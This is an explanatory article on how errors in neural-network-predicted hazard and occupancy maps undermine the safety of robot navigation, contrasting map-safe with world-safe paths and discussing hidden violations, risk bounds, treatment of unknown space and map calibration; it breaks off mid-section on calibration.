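# How errors in predicted maps make reinforcement-learning navigation unsafe, and how to measure it

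## How a robot navigates with a predicted map

Many mobile robots choose where to go using a predicted map, a grid or volume that marks which places are free, occupied or hazardous. A neural network produces the map from sensor data, such as a camera image or a laser scan. A search program or a policy then uses the map to choose the robot's movements. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, learned here by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Rovers, drones, legged robots and wheeled indoor robots all use versions of this arrangement. The predicted map can be wrong, and if the network fails to mark a rock, a policy that avoids every marked hazard can still drive the robot into it.

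### From an image to a hazard map

In *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a simulated rover that has to cross cratered ground on the Moon. The system uses overhead satellite images of the terrain. The same steps could use images from a camera on the rover, but software would also have to project the camera's view onto the ground.

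The image goes into a U-Net, a type of network that assigns a value to every pixel. Training used images paired with masks that label crater pixels 1 and all other pixels 0, and adjusted the network until its output came close to the masks. For each pixel in a new image, the network outputs an estimated probability that the ground there is hazardous.

The result is a hazard map, whose cells record how dangerous it is to be there. An occupancy map is narrower because its cells record only the probability that something solid is there. A pond or a sand slope can end a mission even though it contains nothing solid to hit. A hazard map's measure of danger need not be a probability. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 45 km of driving by NASA's Perseverance rover and measured danger by wheel slip, the share of the commanded movement that the rover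 failed to make. Their score for a patch of ground is the median slip that the model predicts or the width of the range between its low and high estimates, whichever is larger. A patch therefore gets a high score if the predicted slip is high or the prediction is very uncertain.

Occupancy maps usually grow out of many readings. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, who trained one policy for both a drone and a four-legged robot, use the standard update, which the software applies to a cell whenever a new reading of it arrives:

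$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \operatorname{logit}(r) - \operatorname{logit}(b), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $L$ is the log-odds (logit) of the probability that the cell is occupied, $r$ is that probability given the new reading alone, and $b$ is the probability before any reading. If a cell starts at 50% and each reading alone gives 70%, the cell's probability rises to about 84% after two readings and about 93% after three. The method is meant to keep one bad reading from doing much harm.

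Many policies and planners need each cell marked as either hazardous or free, so a threshold is applied to the predicted probabilities. Cells at or above the threshold count as hazardous and the rest as free. With a threshold of 0.5, a cell with a 40% chance of being crater is marked free, and the map no longer records the 40%. The choice of threshold matters a great deal when the network is weak. With a threshold fixed in advance, the network of Bethell and colleagues marked only about 10% of the true crater pixels. Choosing the threshold on held-out images to limit missed hazards raised this to 43%, but lowered the share of marked pixels that really were crater from 45% to 27%. On satellite images of water, where a network of the same design already found 95% of the hazard, the same change raised that to 99% and lowered the share of marked pixels that were water from 96% to 86%.

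A map can also keep intermediate hazard scores. In the planner that Chiu and colleagues modified, a score below the lower threshold adds nothing to a cell's cost, a score between the two thresholds adds cost in proportion to how far it exceeds the lower one, and a score above the upper threshold puts the cell off limits. But each planning cell's score is an average over the finer cells inside it, so averaging a small rock with many safe cells can bring the score below the upper threshold, or even the lower one.

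### Free, occupied and unknown

Some cells have no reading because a wall blocks the view or the sensor does not reach that far, so maps need a third label, unknown. In *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation*, Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman project the points of a depth image onto the floor and use height limits to sort the cells into free and occupied. They trust these labels only out to about 3 metres. For each cell, 25 mm on a side, their map stores the probability that it is occupied and the probability that its status is known. With only the first probability, an occupancy of 50% could mean either conflicting readings or none.

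The robot's designers must then decide how it treats unknown cells, and their choices differ widely. *CISRU* (2023) describes rover software that treats any object its network cannot label, such as a person, as an obstacle. Chiu and colleagues start every unseen cell at a hazard value that the operator sets. *GLST* (Liang, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), which ran a reinforcement-learning policy on a Spot quadruped, fills gaps in the height data with the nearest valid value. This keeps the input complete, but a gap in the middle of flat floor is filled in as flat floor regardless of what is there.

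### What sees, what lies hidden, what comes next

Three different tasks go under the name of map prediction, and they fail in different ways.

The model may classify what is currently in the sensor's view. *Full Stack Navigation, Mapping, and Planning for the Lunar Autonomy Challenge* (2026) describes a lunar rover that uses a network to label each pixel of a camera image as ground, rock, lander, marker or sky. Its mapping software then uses these labels to build a map of where there are and aren't rocks. If the model mislabels something in view, a closer look may correct the error.

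The model may also predict areas that are out of view, such as the floor behind a table or the corridor around a corner. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained their network to do this on scans of real buildings. They scored maps by overlap, which is the number of cells occupied in both the map and the building, divided by the number occupied in either. On a region that included hidden parts, a map made only from visible depth scored 24%, and their anticipated map scored 62%. Most of this gap presumably comes from cells that the visible map left blank. Those blanks correctly mark the space as unobserved, while an anticipated cell marked free is a guess based on what rooms usually look like. They also rewarded the robot during training for correctly predicting cells it had never observed, so that it would learn to stop checking behind tables. That saves time in exploration, and their system won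 the 2020 Habitat PointNav Challenge, a contest in simulated indoor navigation. But skipping these checks is less desirable for safety, because wrong guesses can go undetected.

Finally, the model may forecast where a pedestrian or a car will be a second or two from now and mark that position on the map. Ordinary occupancy maps handle motion badly because they accumulate evidence from past readings and are slow to register a change. If ten readings have each suggested a 30% chance of occupancy and a person then steps into the cell, it takes ten readings of 70% to bring the cell back to 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore leave moving obstacles out of the grid. They track up to five of them separately and give the policy two seconds of each one's past positions and velocities, from which the policy must infer future motion. A forecast map would give the policy the predicted positions directly,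 but no sensor could check them until the predicted time.

### From the map to an action

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, actions and reward. A state is the robot's situation, and the reward is a number that the training program assigns after each action. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

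Bethell and colleagues' rover occupies one pixel and can move up, right, down or left. In one version, the policy receives a short list of numbers: the offset to the goal, the distance to the nearest predicted hazard, whether the rover is inside a predicted hazard, and which moves are allowed. A step onto a pixel marked as hazard earns −1.05. Elsewhere, a step towards the goal earns +0.95 and a step away from it earns −1.05. Reaching the goal adds 50. A step away from the goal and a step back together lower the total reward by only 0.10, so a detour around a marked crater loses little reward, while driving across it loses 1.05 per pixel. The hazard penalty applies only to marked craters, so the rover receives no hazard penalty in training for crossing a crater that the network missed.

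Other designers base the penalty on what happens in the simulated world. In *Robot Navigation with Map-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2020) trained a wheeled robot on local occupancy maps 6 metres across. The robot gained 500 points for reaching the goal, lost 500 for hitting an obstacle and lost 5 at every step, so a collision was penalised as much as 100 extra steps.

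A robot never has the full state. *SegVisRL* (2021) describes a simulated lunar rover that learned from camera images alone, with no direct access to its own speed, rotation or position. The formal model of this condition, called partial observation, is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy receives observations but not the true state. Liang and colleagues model their task this way. Bethell and colleagues use a simpler model with no hidden state, which in effect treats the marked image as the terrain, and leave partial observation to future work.

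Memory helps a robot account for what it cannot currently see. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compared reinforcement-learning policies with and without a recurrent memory in one maze test on a real robot. The policy without memory drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. The policy with memory entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another, and then went to the goal. The test is small, but it shows that a policy can fail this way even when the robot's sensing has no errors.

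### A learned policy and a search planner

The Perseverance rover's software, ENav, searches for a path each time the map changes rather than following a learned policy. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes the steps. ENav generates a tree of candidate paths made of arcs, because the rover cannot steer while it drives. It gives each path a cost from the map and adds an estimate of the cost from the path's end to the goal, computed with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding lowest-cost routes. Starting with the lowest-cost path, it then checks at regular intervals along the path where the rover's wheels, suspension and belly would be on the height map, and rejects any path that breaks a limit.

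A policy does most of its computation during training, on thousands of maps. On the robot, a single pass through the network gives the next action. This is fast, and it handles moving obstacles well. In simulated trials with 100 runs per setting, Xu and colleagues' policy reached the goal in 81 to 94% of runs among moving obstacles, compared with 57 to 71% for an optimisation-based planner. Among fixed obstacles, it only matched the best planners, which also moved more smoothly. A policy's choices are supported only by good returns in training, without an explicit check like ENav's, which can reject a path because a wheel would sit too high on a particular rock.

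Many systems mix the two methods. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built one in which a policy picks a distant goal on the map, a shortest-path planner finds a route to it, and another policy chooses the individual moves. Map errors affect all of these designs, including ENav, whose wheel check uses a height map from stereo cameras.

### Why designers put a map in between

Xu and colleagues give practical reasons for using a map instead of training a network to turn camera pixels directly into wheel commands, though they grant that raw sensor data preserves the most information. Policies need far more practice than a real robot can safely get, so they train in simulation, and simulated camera images differ from real ones much more than simulated distances to obstacles do. A map also makes sensors interchangeable. Their policy receives 144 distances, which software measures along rays through the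 map, and it ran on the drone and the quadruped with a camera, a laser scanner or both.

The evidence that the map itself improves driving is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that their map-based policy succeeded in 94% of simulated runs, compared with 85% for a policy that used laser readings, but the two policies also differed in learning algorithm and training schedule.

The other advantage of a predicted map is that an engineer can compare it with the true map, the actual layout of obstacles, and count the errors before the robot moves. This works only if the policy acts on the map that the engineer sees. The policy of Liang and colleagues acts on a learned internal memory, which their software decodes into a map only for viewing, so a good-looking map is weaker evidence of how that policy will act.

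The drawback is that the map can leave out evidence that is in the raw image. A faint crater rim may be present in the image but missing from the map after thresholding, and a policy that sees only the map cannot recover it. Some designs reduce this problem. In a second version of their system, Bethell and colleagues lay the hazard mask over the original image and give the policy both, so it could still detect the rim. However, their reward doesn't train it to do so, because the penalty is still based on the mask.

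### Missed hazards and false alarms

A predicted map can contain missed hazards, which are dangerous places marked as free, and false alarms, which are free places marked as dangerous. Liang and colleagues found both errors on a real Spot robot. Both came from using a height map, which stores one height per cell. Overhanging objects therefore appeared as obstacles even where the robot had room to walk underneath, while thin chair and table legs could be missing from the map.

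Both errors are common in current systems. On Martian driving data not used in training, Chiu and colleagues' model missed about 30% of the unsafe pixels, and about 17% of the pixels it marked unsafe were false alarms.

A missed hazard can cause a collision or, on Mars, the loss of the rover. Xu and colleagues tested how different faults affect a policy trained in a clean simulation. Randomly deleting moving obstacles from the policy's input lowered its success rate by more than 5 percentage points at every level of difficulty. Noise, delay and sluggish control each lowered it by about 1 to 3 points.

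A false alarm forces the robot to take a detour, or to stop if it closes the only way through. According to *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), the planner that drove the earlier rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity struggled where rocks lay close together, because it gave each spot the worst value found within a rover's width, which in effect enlarged every rock. Perseverance's designers expected such ground, so they gave it the wheel-by-wheel check. In simulations by Bethell and colleagues, however, a rover reached its goal about as often with the more cautious maps as with the incautious ones, on terrain that evidently left room to go around.

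## Safe on the map and safe in the world

An engineer can check a robot's path against the predicted map or against the true map, and the two checks can give different results. A path is map-safe if it touches no hazard on the predicted map that the robot had when it chose each action. A path is world-safe if it touches no hazard in the world. A path that is map-safe but not world-safe is a hidden violation, because the predicted map doesn't show that the robot touched a hazard.

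### Checking a path

Let $S_t$ be the space that the map claims is free when the robot chooses action $t$, and let $P_t$ be the ground that the robot's body covers while it carries out that action. If $F$ is the space that really is free, then

$$\text{map-safe: } P_t \subseteq S_t \text{ for every } t, \qquad \text{world-safe: } P_t \subseteq F \text{ for every } t.$$

A collision check should cover the robot's whole body, because a robot half a metre wide hits a post that its centre clears by 10 cm. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026) applies such a check to paths that a model predicts for sidewalk robots (the model is not a reinforcement-learning policy). A timestep counts as a collision if any cell under the robot's circular footprint holds an obstacle on the true map, even if the model's own map misses that obstacle. The collision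 rate was 2.79% for a model trained without occupancy labels and 2.37% for one trained with them.

The time index on $S_t$ matters because robots revise their maps. Suppose a rover crosses a cell that its map marks as free, and a closer image four steps later reveals a crater there. On the final map, the policy appears to have driven into a marked crater, but it did nothing wrong given the map it had at the time, which missed the hazard. The final map can also hide a policy's mistake, if the policy drives through a shadow marked as rock and the rover later marks that cell as free. An engineer who wants to tell bad maps from bad driving therefore has to log the map at every action.

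### When map-safe implies world-safe

*Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (Agrawal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a map as correct if the space it marks as free, $S_t$, lies inside the true free space, $F$. If this holds at every step, every path that is safe on the map is also safe in the world, because $P_t \subseteq S_t \subseteq F$. The condition does not limit false alarms, so a map that marks no space as free satisfies it, although the robot then cannot move.

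Agrawal and colleagues also recorded a hidden violation on a real rover. A person drove it by joystick, using only the camera feed and the map, and a safety filter stopped the rover if its path over the next half second would leave the claimed free space. The rover mapped a narrow tunnel while driving through it, explored the corridors beyond, and then reversed back through the tunnel, so its camera never saw the obstacles again. By then, small errors in the rover's estimate of its own motion had added up, and the map showed it in the middle of the free tunnel when it hit an obstacle.

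The rover's position relative to the map was wrong, although it had mapped the tunnel accurately on the way in. No learned policy was driving. Because of such position errors, Agrawal and colleagues require $S_t \subseteq F$ in coordinates fixed to the robot's body, and shrink the claimed free space as the errors build up so that the condition still holds.

### Why accuracy is the wrong test

If a map of a 10,000-cell grid has only one error, marking a rock in the only doorway as free, it is 99.99% accurate, but every map-safe path through the doorway hits the rock. A second map of the same grid marks all the hazards correctly but also marks 3,000 free cells as blocked. Every map-safe path on it is world-safe, even though it is only 70% accurate.

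Accuracy is especially misleading where hazards are rare. *AquaBEV-Nav* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts maps for an underwater robot from single camera images. Solid structure fills only 2.08% of the observed cells in its training data, so a map with every cell marked free would be about 97.9% accurate on those cells but miss every obstacle.

Overlap ignores the cells that are free on both maps, so it would give that empty map a score of zero. But it treats missed hazards and false alarms alike. On the satellite images of water used by Bethell and colleagues, the ordinary network's maps had an overlap of 93%. Their most cautious method found more of the water, 99.7%, but its overlap was only 73%. Policies trained on the cautious maps generally spent less time in the actual water, so choosing the map with the higher overlap would have been more dangerous.

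A robot can also avoid collisions when $S_t \subseteq F$ fails, as long as it stays away from the cells in $S_t$ that are outside $F$. Dong and colleagues' maps included only 56% of the structure cells in a typical frame, with an overlap of 37%, yet their robot had no collisions in simulated reefs. The robot combines many frames into one map, which had a higher overlap in their tests. It uses a vision-language model to choose where to go and a conventional planner to get there, with no reinforcement-learning policy. They used only ten reef environments, so the result doesn't establish that collisions would be rare over thousands of runs.

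### A bound on the risk

When a path enters a true hazard, the map held at that moment either shows the hazard or misses it. A run that is unsafe in the world must therefore enter a shown hazard, a missed hazard, or both. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$P(\text{unsafe in the world}) \le P(\text{path enters a shown hazard}) + P(\text{path enters a missed hazard}).$$

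Better training or a stricter planner can reduce the shown-hazard term, and a planner that never enters marked cells brings it to zero. The missed-hazard term remains and depends on where the policy goes, so the map's average error can be a poor predictor of it.

For example, suppose a wall 20 cells long stands between the robot and its goal, and the map misses each wall cell independently with a probability of 5%. A robot that drives at a randomly chosen wall cell has a 5% chance of hitting one the map missed. A policy that looks for a short route will use any gap in the mapped wall, and the chance of at least one gap is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Because a missed wall cell looks like an opening, a policy that is good at finding routes can enter missed hazards at a far higher rate than the map's average error.

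A robot's route also affects its map, because it determines the viewpoints from which the robot sees obstacles. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect on a four-legged robot crossing an 8-by-8-metre room with four to eight chairs. The robot used a conventional planner, not reinforcement learning. A pre-trained network drew boxes around the chairs, and the researchers enlarged the boxes by a fixed margin chosen using simulated rooms. Limiting errors averaged over rooms and viewpoints gave a margin of 2 cm. Requiring the boxes to cover every chair from every sampled viewpoint in at least 85% of rooms gave 73 cm. Across 30 real layouts, the robot with the 2 cm margin misjudged occupied space as free in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With the 73 cm margin, it stayed safe in 90% of trials.

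Dixit and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in what the robot sees. Enlarging the boxes changes the route, so the robot sees the chairs from new viewpoints, and the error rate measured from the old ones no longer applies. The larger margin avoids this because it must work from all the sampled viewpoints, whichever route the robot takes. In effect, it makes $S_t \subseteq F$ hold in at least 85% of rooms, and since the planner stays out of marked space, the bound then limits collisions to at most 15% of rooms. This assumes that the obstacles stay still and that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms.

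Correcting the map also has effects that are hard to predict. In *Diagnosing and Dynamically Filtering Occupancy World Models for Active Mapping*, Zhang, Liang and Zhang (2026) added missing true surfaces to the map used by a fixed 3D-scanning planner. Scanning went faster at first, but final coverage of the scene fell by 2.6 percentage points. They measured coverage, not collisions, so this is only indirect evidence about safety, but it shows that a more accurate map can lead a robot to take a worse route.

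### Counting hidden violations

Suppose that a policy makes 1,000 runs in a simulator, where the engineer has the true map, and that each run gets one label for the predicted map and one for the world. These made-up counts show how the labels combine:

| | Safe in the world | Unsafe in the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe on the map** | 930 | 40 | 970 |
| **Unsafe on the map** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
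| **Total** | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The 40 runs that were safe only on the map are hidden violations and make up 4.0% of all runs. The safety gap is the share of runs that are unsafe in the world minus the share that are unsafe on the predicted map. Here it is 4.5% − 3.0% = 1.5 percentage points, much smaller than the rate of hidden violations.

False alarms account for the difference. The 5 runs that were unsafe on both maps cancel in the subtraction, which leaves 40 hidden violations minus 25 runs that entered only false alarms. If there had been 40 of those runs too, the safety gap would have been zero, though the robot would have crashed just as often. If the policy learned to drive around the false alarms, so that the 25 runs became safe on both maps, the gap would grow to 4.0 points although the robot was no more dangerous than before. The gap still measures how far a safety figure computed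 on the map understates the real risk. An engineer needs the count of hidden violations to find out how often the map fails without warning, and estimating the rate of rare violations well takes far more than 1,000 runs.

The table also shows how loose the bound can be. At most 5 runs entered a shown hazard, and between 40 and 45 entered a missed one, so the two terms add up to between 4.5% and 5.0%, close to the true 4.5%. Replacing the shown-hazard term with the share of all runs that were unsafe on the map gives 3.0% plus at least 4.0%, or at least 7.0%. This bound is still valid, but false alarms inflate it.

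Map errors may also explain some of the 5 runs that were unsafe on both maps. A robot driving at 3 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 metres to stop. If a wall first appears on its map only 1 metre ahead, the robot enters cells now marked as occupied even though it brakes as hard as it can. By the definitions, this run is unsafe on the map and is not a hidden violation, even though the map missed the wall when there was still time to stop. Logging how long before contact each hazard first appeared on the map would allow these late detections to be counted separately.

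Figures computed only on the map can hide all of this. In one of Bethell and colleagues' lunar environments, a policy trained on ordinary thresholded maps earned about as much reward as those trained on more cautious maps, but spent about a third of its training time inside true craters.

### What the usual safety claims assume

Much published work on safe navigation proves that a robot is safe relative to the state or map it receives. Such a proof can be correct and still establish little about safety in the world, which also depends on other conditions.

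Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost alongside the usual reward, such as 1 for each step inside a hazard, and limits the expected total cost per run to a number $d$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of training, every policy selected for use meets this limit on average. Individual runs can exceed it. With $d = 0.05$, a policy can meet the limit even if it spends five steps in a crater in one run out of a hundred, as long as it avoids hazards in the rest.

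How the limit relates to real safety depends on which map training uses to compute the cost. If training uses the predicted map, the limit applies only to hazards marked on it. If training uses the true map from a simulator, the limit applies to real contact, but only for worlds and map errors like those in training. Bethell and colleagues write that constrained methods assume the robot's observations capture all relevant hazards. This seems slightly too strong when the cost comes from the true map, because a policy could meet the limit by avoiding the kinds of places where maps tend to be wrong. But if missed hazards look exactly like free ground, the policy can't distinguish the two, and may be able to meet the limit only by hardly moving.

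A safety filter checks each command before the robot carries it out and changes or replaces any that would break a constraint. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the filter needs a correct computation, fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action the robot can perform, and a fallback if the computation fails. For a filter that works from a map, justified error bounds mean that there must be a reason to believe $S_t \subseteq F$. Nothing justified that belief for Agrawal and colleagues' filter once the rover's position had drifted, and the filter let the rover reverse into the obstacle.

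Compressing the robot's observations can also make a safety filter refuse safe moves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) considers filters that receive only a learned summary of the robot's state. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same summary, the filter has to accept both or refuse both, so to refuse every unsafe move in the data, it must also refuse every safe move with a matching summary. The same applies to a filter that works from a thresholded map, where flat ground and a faint crater can both be free cells.

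A filter can allow for uncertainty about the state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests a shield on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in a predicted set. The set contains the true state with a probability that the user chooses, but this probability applies to each observation separately. At 99%, the set would miss the true state once, on average, in a run with 100 observations.

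A plan is usually called "collision-free" if it avoids the obstacles that the robot has sensed. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), reinforcement learning guides a controller that optimises short trajectories, and the constraint that defines unsafe states depends on a history of sensor measurements. The plan is safe in the world only if the sensor detects every obstacle on the route early enough for the robot to avoid it. Even Agrawal and colleagues, whose method is designed to correct maps, assume that the camera detects every obstacle in its field of view. Their guarantee excludes glass doors, which depth cameras often fail to detect.

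### Unknown space

The bound works only if every hazard counts as either shown on the map or missed, so an engineer has to decide whether unknown cells count as free or blocked. If they count as free, a rock in an unknown cell is a missed hazard, and hitting it is a hidden violation. If they count as blocked, the run is unsafe on the map as soon as the robot enters one, whether or not it contains a rock. The same 1,000 runs can therefore produce two different tables, and readers need to know which rule the engineer used to interpret the results.

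**Counting unknown space as free** gives short, fast routes. The planner in *Guided Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Dynamics in Unknown Environments* (2023) does this and replans when an obstacle comes into view, but by then the robot may be moving too fast to follow the new plan. In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) give the example of a robot whose stopping distance at top speed is greater than its sensing range. If it accelerates towards the goal and an obstacle stands far enough along the route, it will crash even if it brakes as soon as it senses the obstacle. They call a policy safe only if its actions avoid collision in every world that fits what the robot has perceived so far. When any unseen space might be solid, such a policy must never enter an inevitable collision state, from which every available action leads to a crash. Their guarantee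 assumes noise-free perception and a known position, so it does not cover a robot whose map shows an obstacle as free space.

**Counting unknown space as blocked** removes that risk if the robot can always stop inside known free space and that space really is free. But it also slows the robot, because every plan must end at a standstill inside known free space. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) points out that such plans are short and that the need to brake at the end slows the robot from the start. The robot can also get stuck if the only route to the goal crosses ground that it cannot observe from where it is allowed to stand.

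**Treating unknown space as passable at low speed** is a compromise, and a simple calculation gives the speed. A robot with reaction time $\tau$ and braking deceleration $b$ can stop within the distance $d$ that it can see ahead if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d.$$

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot that can see 3 metres ahead can drive at up to about 3.1 m/s and still stop within that distance. At a corner where it can see only half a metre, it must slow to about 1.1 m/s. Limiting speed this way works because the robot observes each cell before its body gets there. It doesn't help with glass that the sensor never registers or with a person walking into the robot, and on loose sand the braking figure may be wrong. Low speed still makes many collisions less damaging.

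Tordesillas and colleagues found a way to keep most of the speed. At each planning step, their system computes one trajectory through known and unknown space towards the goal, and another that branches off from it and stops inside known free space. The robot follows the first trajectory only as far as the branch, and takes the stopping trajectory if it cannot find a new plan in time. In experiments without reinforcement learning, their drone flew through unknown cluttered spaces at up to 7.8 m/s, about twice as fast as earlier methods, and a wheeled robot drove at its top speed of 2 m/s.

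The same division suits predicted maps, because a prediction about a hidden corridor can be useful for choosing a route without being reliable enough to drive on. In *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2019), predictions guide the plan beyond the edge of observed space, while the part that the robot carries out stays in known free space and away from inevitable collision states. A wrong prediction then leads only to a detour, provided that the known free space really is free. A reinforcement-learning policy can follow this rule only if its input distinguishes cells observed to be free from cells predicted to be free, and many maps give both the same label.

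## Checking the map before training on it

Before training a policy on a predicted map, an engineer can check the map by running the network that predicts it on recorded sensor data from places with a known layout. This check takes little effort and reveals faults that would otherwise affect what the policy learns, but it can't show where the policy will drive.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors begin in the sensor. Light from a laser scanner or depth camera mostly passes through clear glass, so the map shows free space up to whatever stands behind the pane. A cable or a chair leg can fall between two laser beams. Both faults produce missed hazards. In the dark, an ordinary camera can fail to get a usable reading, which leaves cells of the map blank. Counting those cells as free produces missed hazards, while counting them as blocked produces false alarms.

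Depth images can have blanks even in good light. In *Out of the Box*, Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021) ran a mapping system based on that of Ramakrishnan and colleagues on a small wheeled robot in an office. The depth camera left gaps in its images, which they filled from neighbouring pixels, so the mapping network's input did not distinguish guesses from measurements. They also counted only points between 30 and 60 cm above the floor as obstacles, so a box 25 cm high would count as floor even though it would stop the robot.

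Stereo cameras often add obstacles that aren't there. *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps* (Banfi, Woo and Campbell, 2022) models depth-camera noise as concentrated around the edges of objects and growing with the square of the distance. Stray points around a distant box make it look wider than it is, which is a false alarm.

An error in the robot's estimated position causes both false alarms and missed hazards. If the map shows a wall 10 cm too far to the left, it creates a strip of false alarm on the wall's left side and a strip of missed hazard on its right. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of position error by giving their system perfect local maps. After 500 steps in small buildings, the map it assembled overlapped the true map by 93% with exact positions, but only 67% with noisy movement and position readings. Their learned predictor reached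 71% under the same noise, so perfect local maps brought no gain once the position was uncertain. An early method in *Occupancy Grids* (2013) blurs the map by the position uncertainty before adding each new reading. This accounts for the uncertainty, but it also spreads a thin wall over many cells, each of which may then fall below the threshold.

A network that predicts unseen space can mistake free space for occupied space, or the reverse. In one run, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' robot stayed in one part of a house because the network had wrongly predicted that a narrow corridor was occupied. A network makes the opposite error if it predicts clear floor behind a sofa where there is a stool. Which error is more common depends largely on how the network was trained.

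A wrong forecast of motion usually puts a false alarm where the model expected the pedestrian and a missed hazard where the pedestrian actually goes. Averaging possible futures into one map can leave only the missed hazard. If a pedestrian is equally likely to go in any of five directions, the cells in each direction get a probability of 0.2, and with a threshold of 0.5 the map shows no pedestrian anywhere. *CoopUQ* (2026) describes a system for several robots that draws many possible futures from a model instead of reducing the future to one such map. The system gives a reinforcement-learning policy the predicted maps and a map of how much the futures differ. The differences are often largest near pedestrians and in hidden areas.

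Raising the threshold for treating a cell as an obstacle reduces false alarms but misses more hazards, and lowering it does the opposite. Banfi and colleagues tested an ordinary planner that treated every cell above 30% as an obstacle. In a noisy simulation with a mapping range of 7 metres, the planner reported that a reachable goal was unreachable in 79 of 80 runs from one group of starting points. When the range was cut to 3.5 metres, where the readings were reliable, it reached the goal in all 80 runs.

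### How map predictors learn

Most predictors learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. For a cell with label $y$ (1 if occupied, 0 if free) and predicted probability $p$, the penalty is

$$-\left[\,w\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used $w = 1$, which weights both errors equally. With this weight, if a fraction $q$ of similar-looking cells are occupied, the average penalty is lowest at $p = q$. Training therefore pushes the network towards calibrated probabilities, at least in places like those it trained on.

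They scored the result by overlap and compared it with trivial maps. A map with every cell marked occupied had an overlap of 25% on occupied cells, slightly more than the 24% of a map made only from visible depth, so a low score is little evidence that a map is informative. Any overlap score should therefore appear next to the scores of an all-free and an all-occupied map.

Katyal, Polevoy and colleagues (2020), in *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps*, gave occupied cells an additional weight of 5, because they were much rarer than free and unknown ones. This made the predicted walls sharper. It also changes what the output means. With only two labels and weight $w$, the penalty is lowest at

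$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

With $w = 5$, the network predicts 36% for a cell with a true 10% chance of being occupied, and a 50% threshold on its predictions is equivalent to a 17% threshold on the true probability. The network misses fewer hazards, but an engineer has to invert the formula before reading its output as a probability.

Their network extended a 6-by-6-metre map to 7.5 by 7.5 metres for a small race car. It learned from the car's recordings, with the partial map as input and the map made after further exploration as the target. Small false specks in the predictions made the planner swerve or fail to find any path, so the researchers filtered out the specks and used predictions only where the observed map was blank. This restriction matters for safety because a filter that deletes specks from the observed map could delete a real pole.

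The car used a conventional planner. Without prediction, it succeeded in all five runs at 3 m/s but only one of five at 4 m/s. With prediction, it succeeded in three of five runs at 4 m/s, and in four of five after more training in the test building. Five runs per setting are too few to estimate a collision rate.

In *ProxMaP*, Sharma, Chen and Tokekar (2023) predicted a map of only the space the robot could enter next. In simulated living rooms, they recorded the view ahead and two more views, from 30 cm to the left and right. The network learned to predict the combined map of all three views from the central view alone. This removes the need to scan a building first, but anything hidden from all three views is missing from the training target.

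Their main network labelled 92% of cells correctly but found only 67% of the occupied ones. It labelled the other occupied cells free or unknown. The published scores don't separate these two errors, which matters because a robot that avoids unknown space is in danger only from the occupied cells labelled free. A variant that predicted probabilities directly was 91% accurate and found 76% of the occupied cells, but only 60% of the cells it marked occupied really were, compared with 88% for the main network. So although the two networks had nearly the same accuracy, the main one missed more hazards and the variant raised more false alarms.

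With a shortest-path planner, the main network's predictions raised a combined score for arrival and travel time from 0.59 to 0.66. The robot drove faster where the network predicted free space with high confidence, so a collision caused by a confident error would have happened at higher speed. Sharma and colleagues did not report collisions.

A more recent system, described in *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (Mahesh, Poyrazoglu et al., 2025), allows a cleaner comparison. It predicts the space around the next corner for a controller that optimises sampled trajectories, without reinforcement learning. In simulated corridors at 3 m/s, averaged over four levels of difficulty, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 66% of runs with only the sensor map, and in 93% with the true map of the hidden space and the correct intermediate goals.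 Replacing the true map with the predicted one, while keeping the correct goals, lowered average success to 90%. At the hardest level, success fell from 88% to 74%.

At 2 m/s, the full system succeeded in 89% of runs and the sensor map alone in 88%, so prediction helped only when the robot drove too fast to react to what it saw. The robot also received correct instructions about upcoming turns from a program that knew the whole layout, so part of the full system's advantage over the sensor map comes from those instructions.

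### Testing calibration

To test calibration, an engineer sorts cells from held-out places into bins by predicted probability, such as 0–5% and 5–15%, and counts how many cells in each bin are occupied. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - f_b\right|,$$

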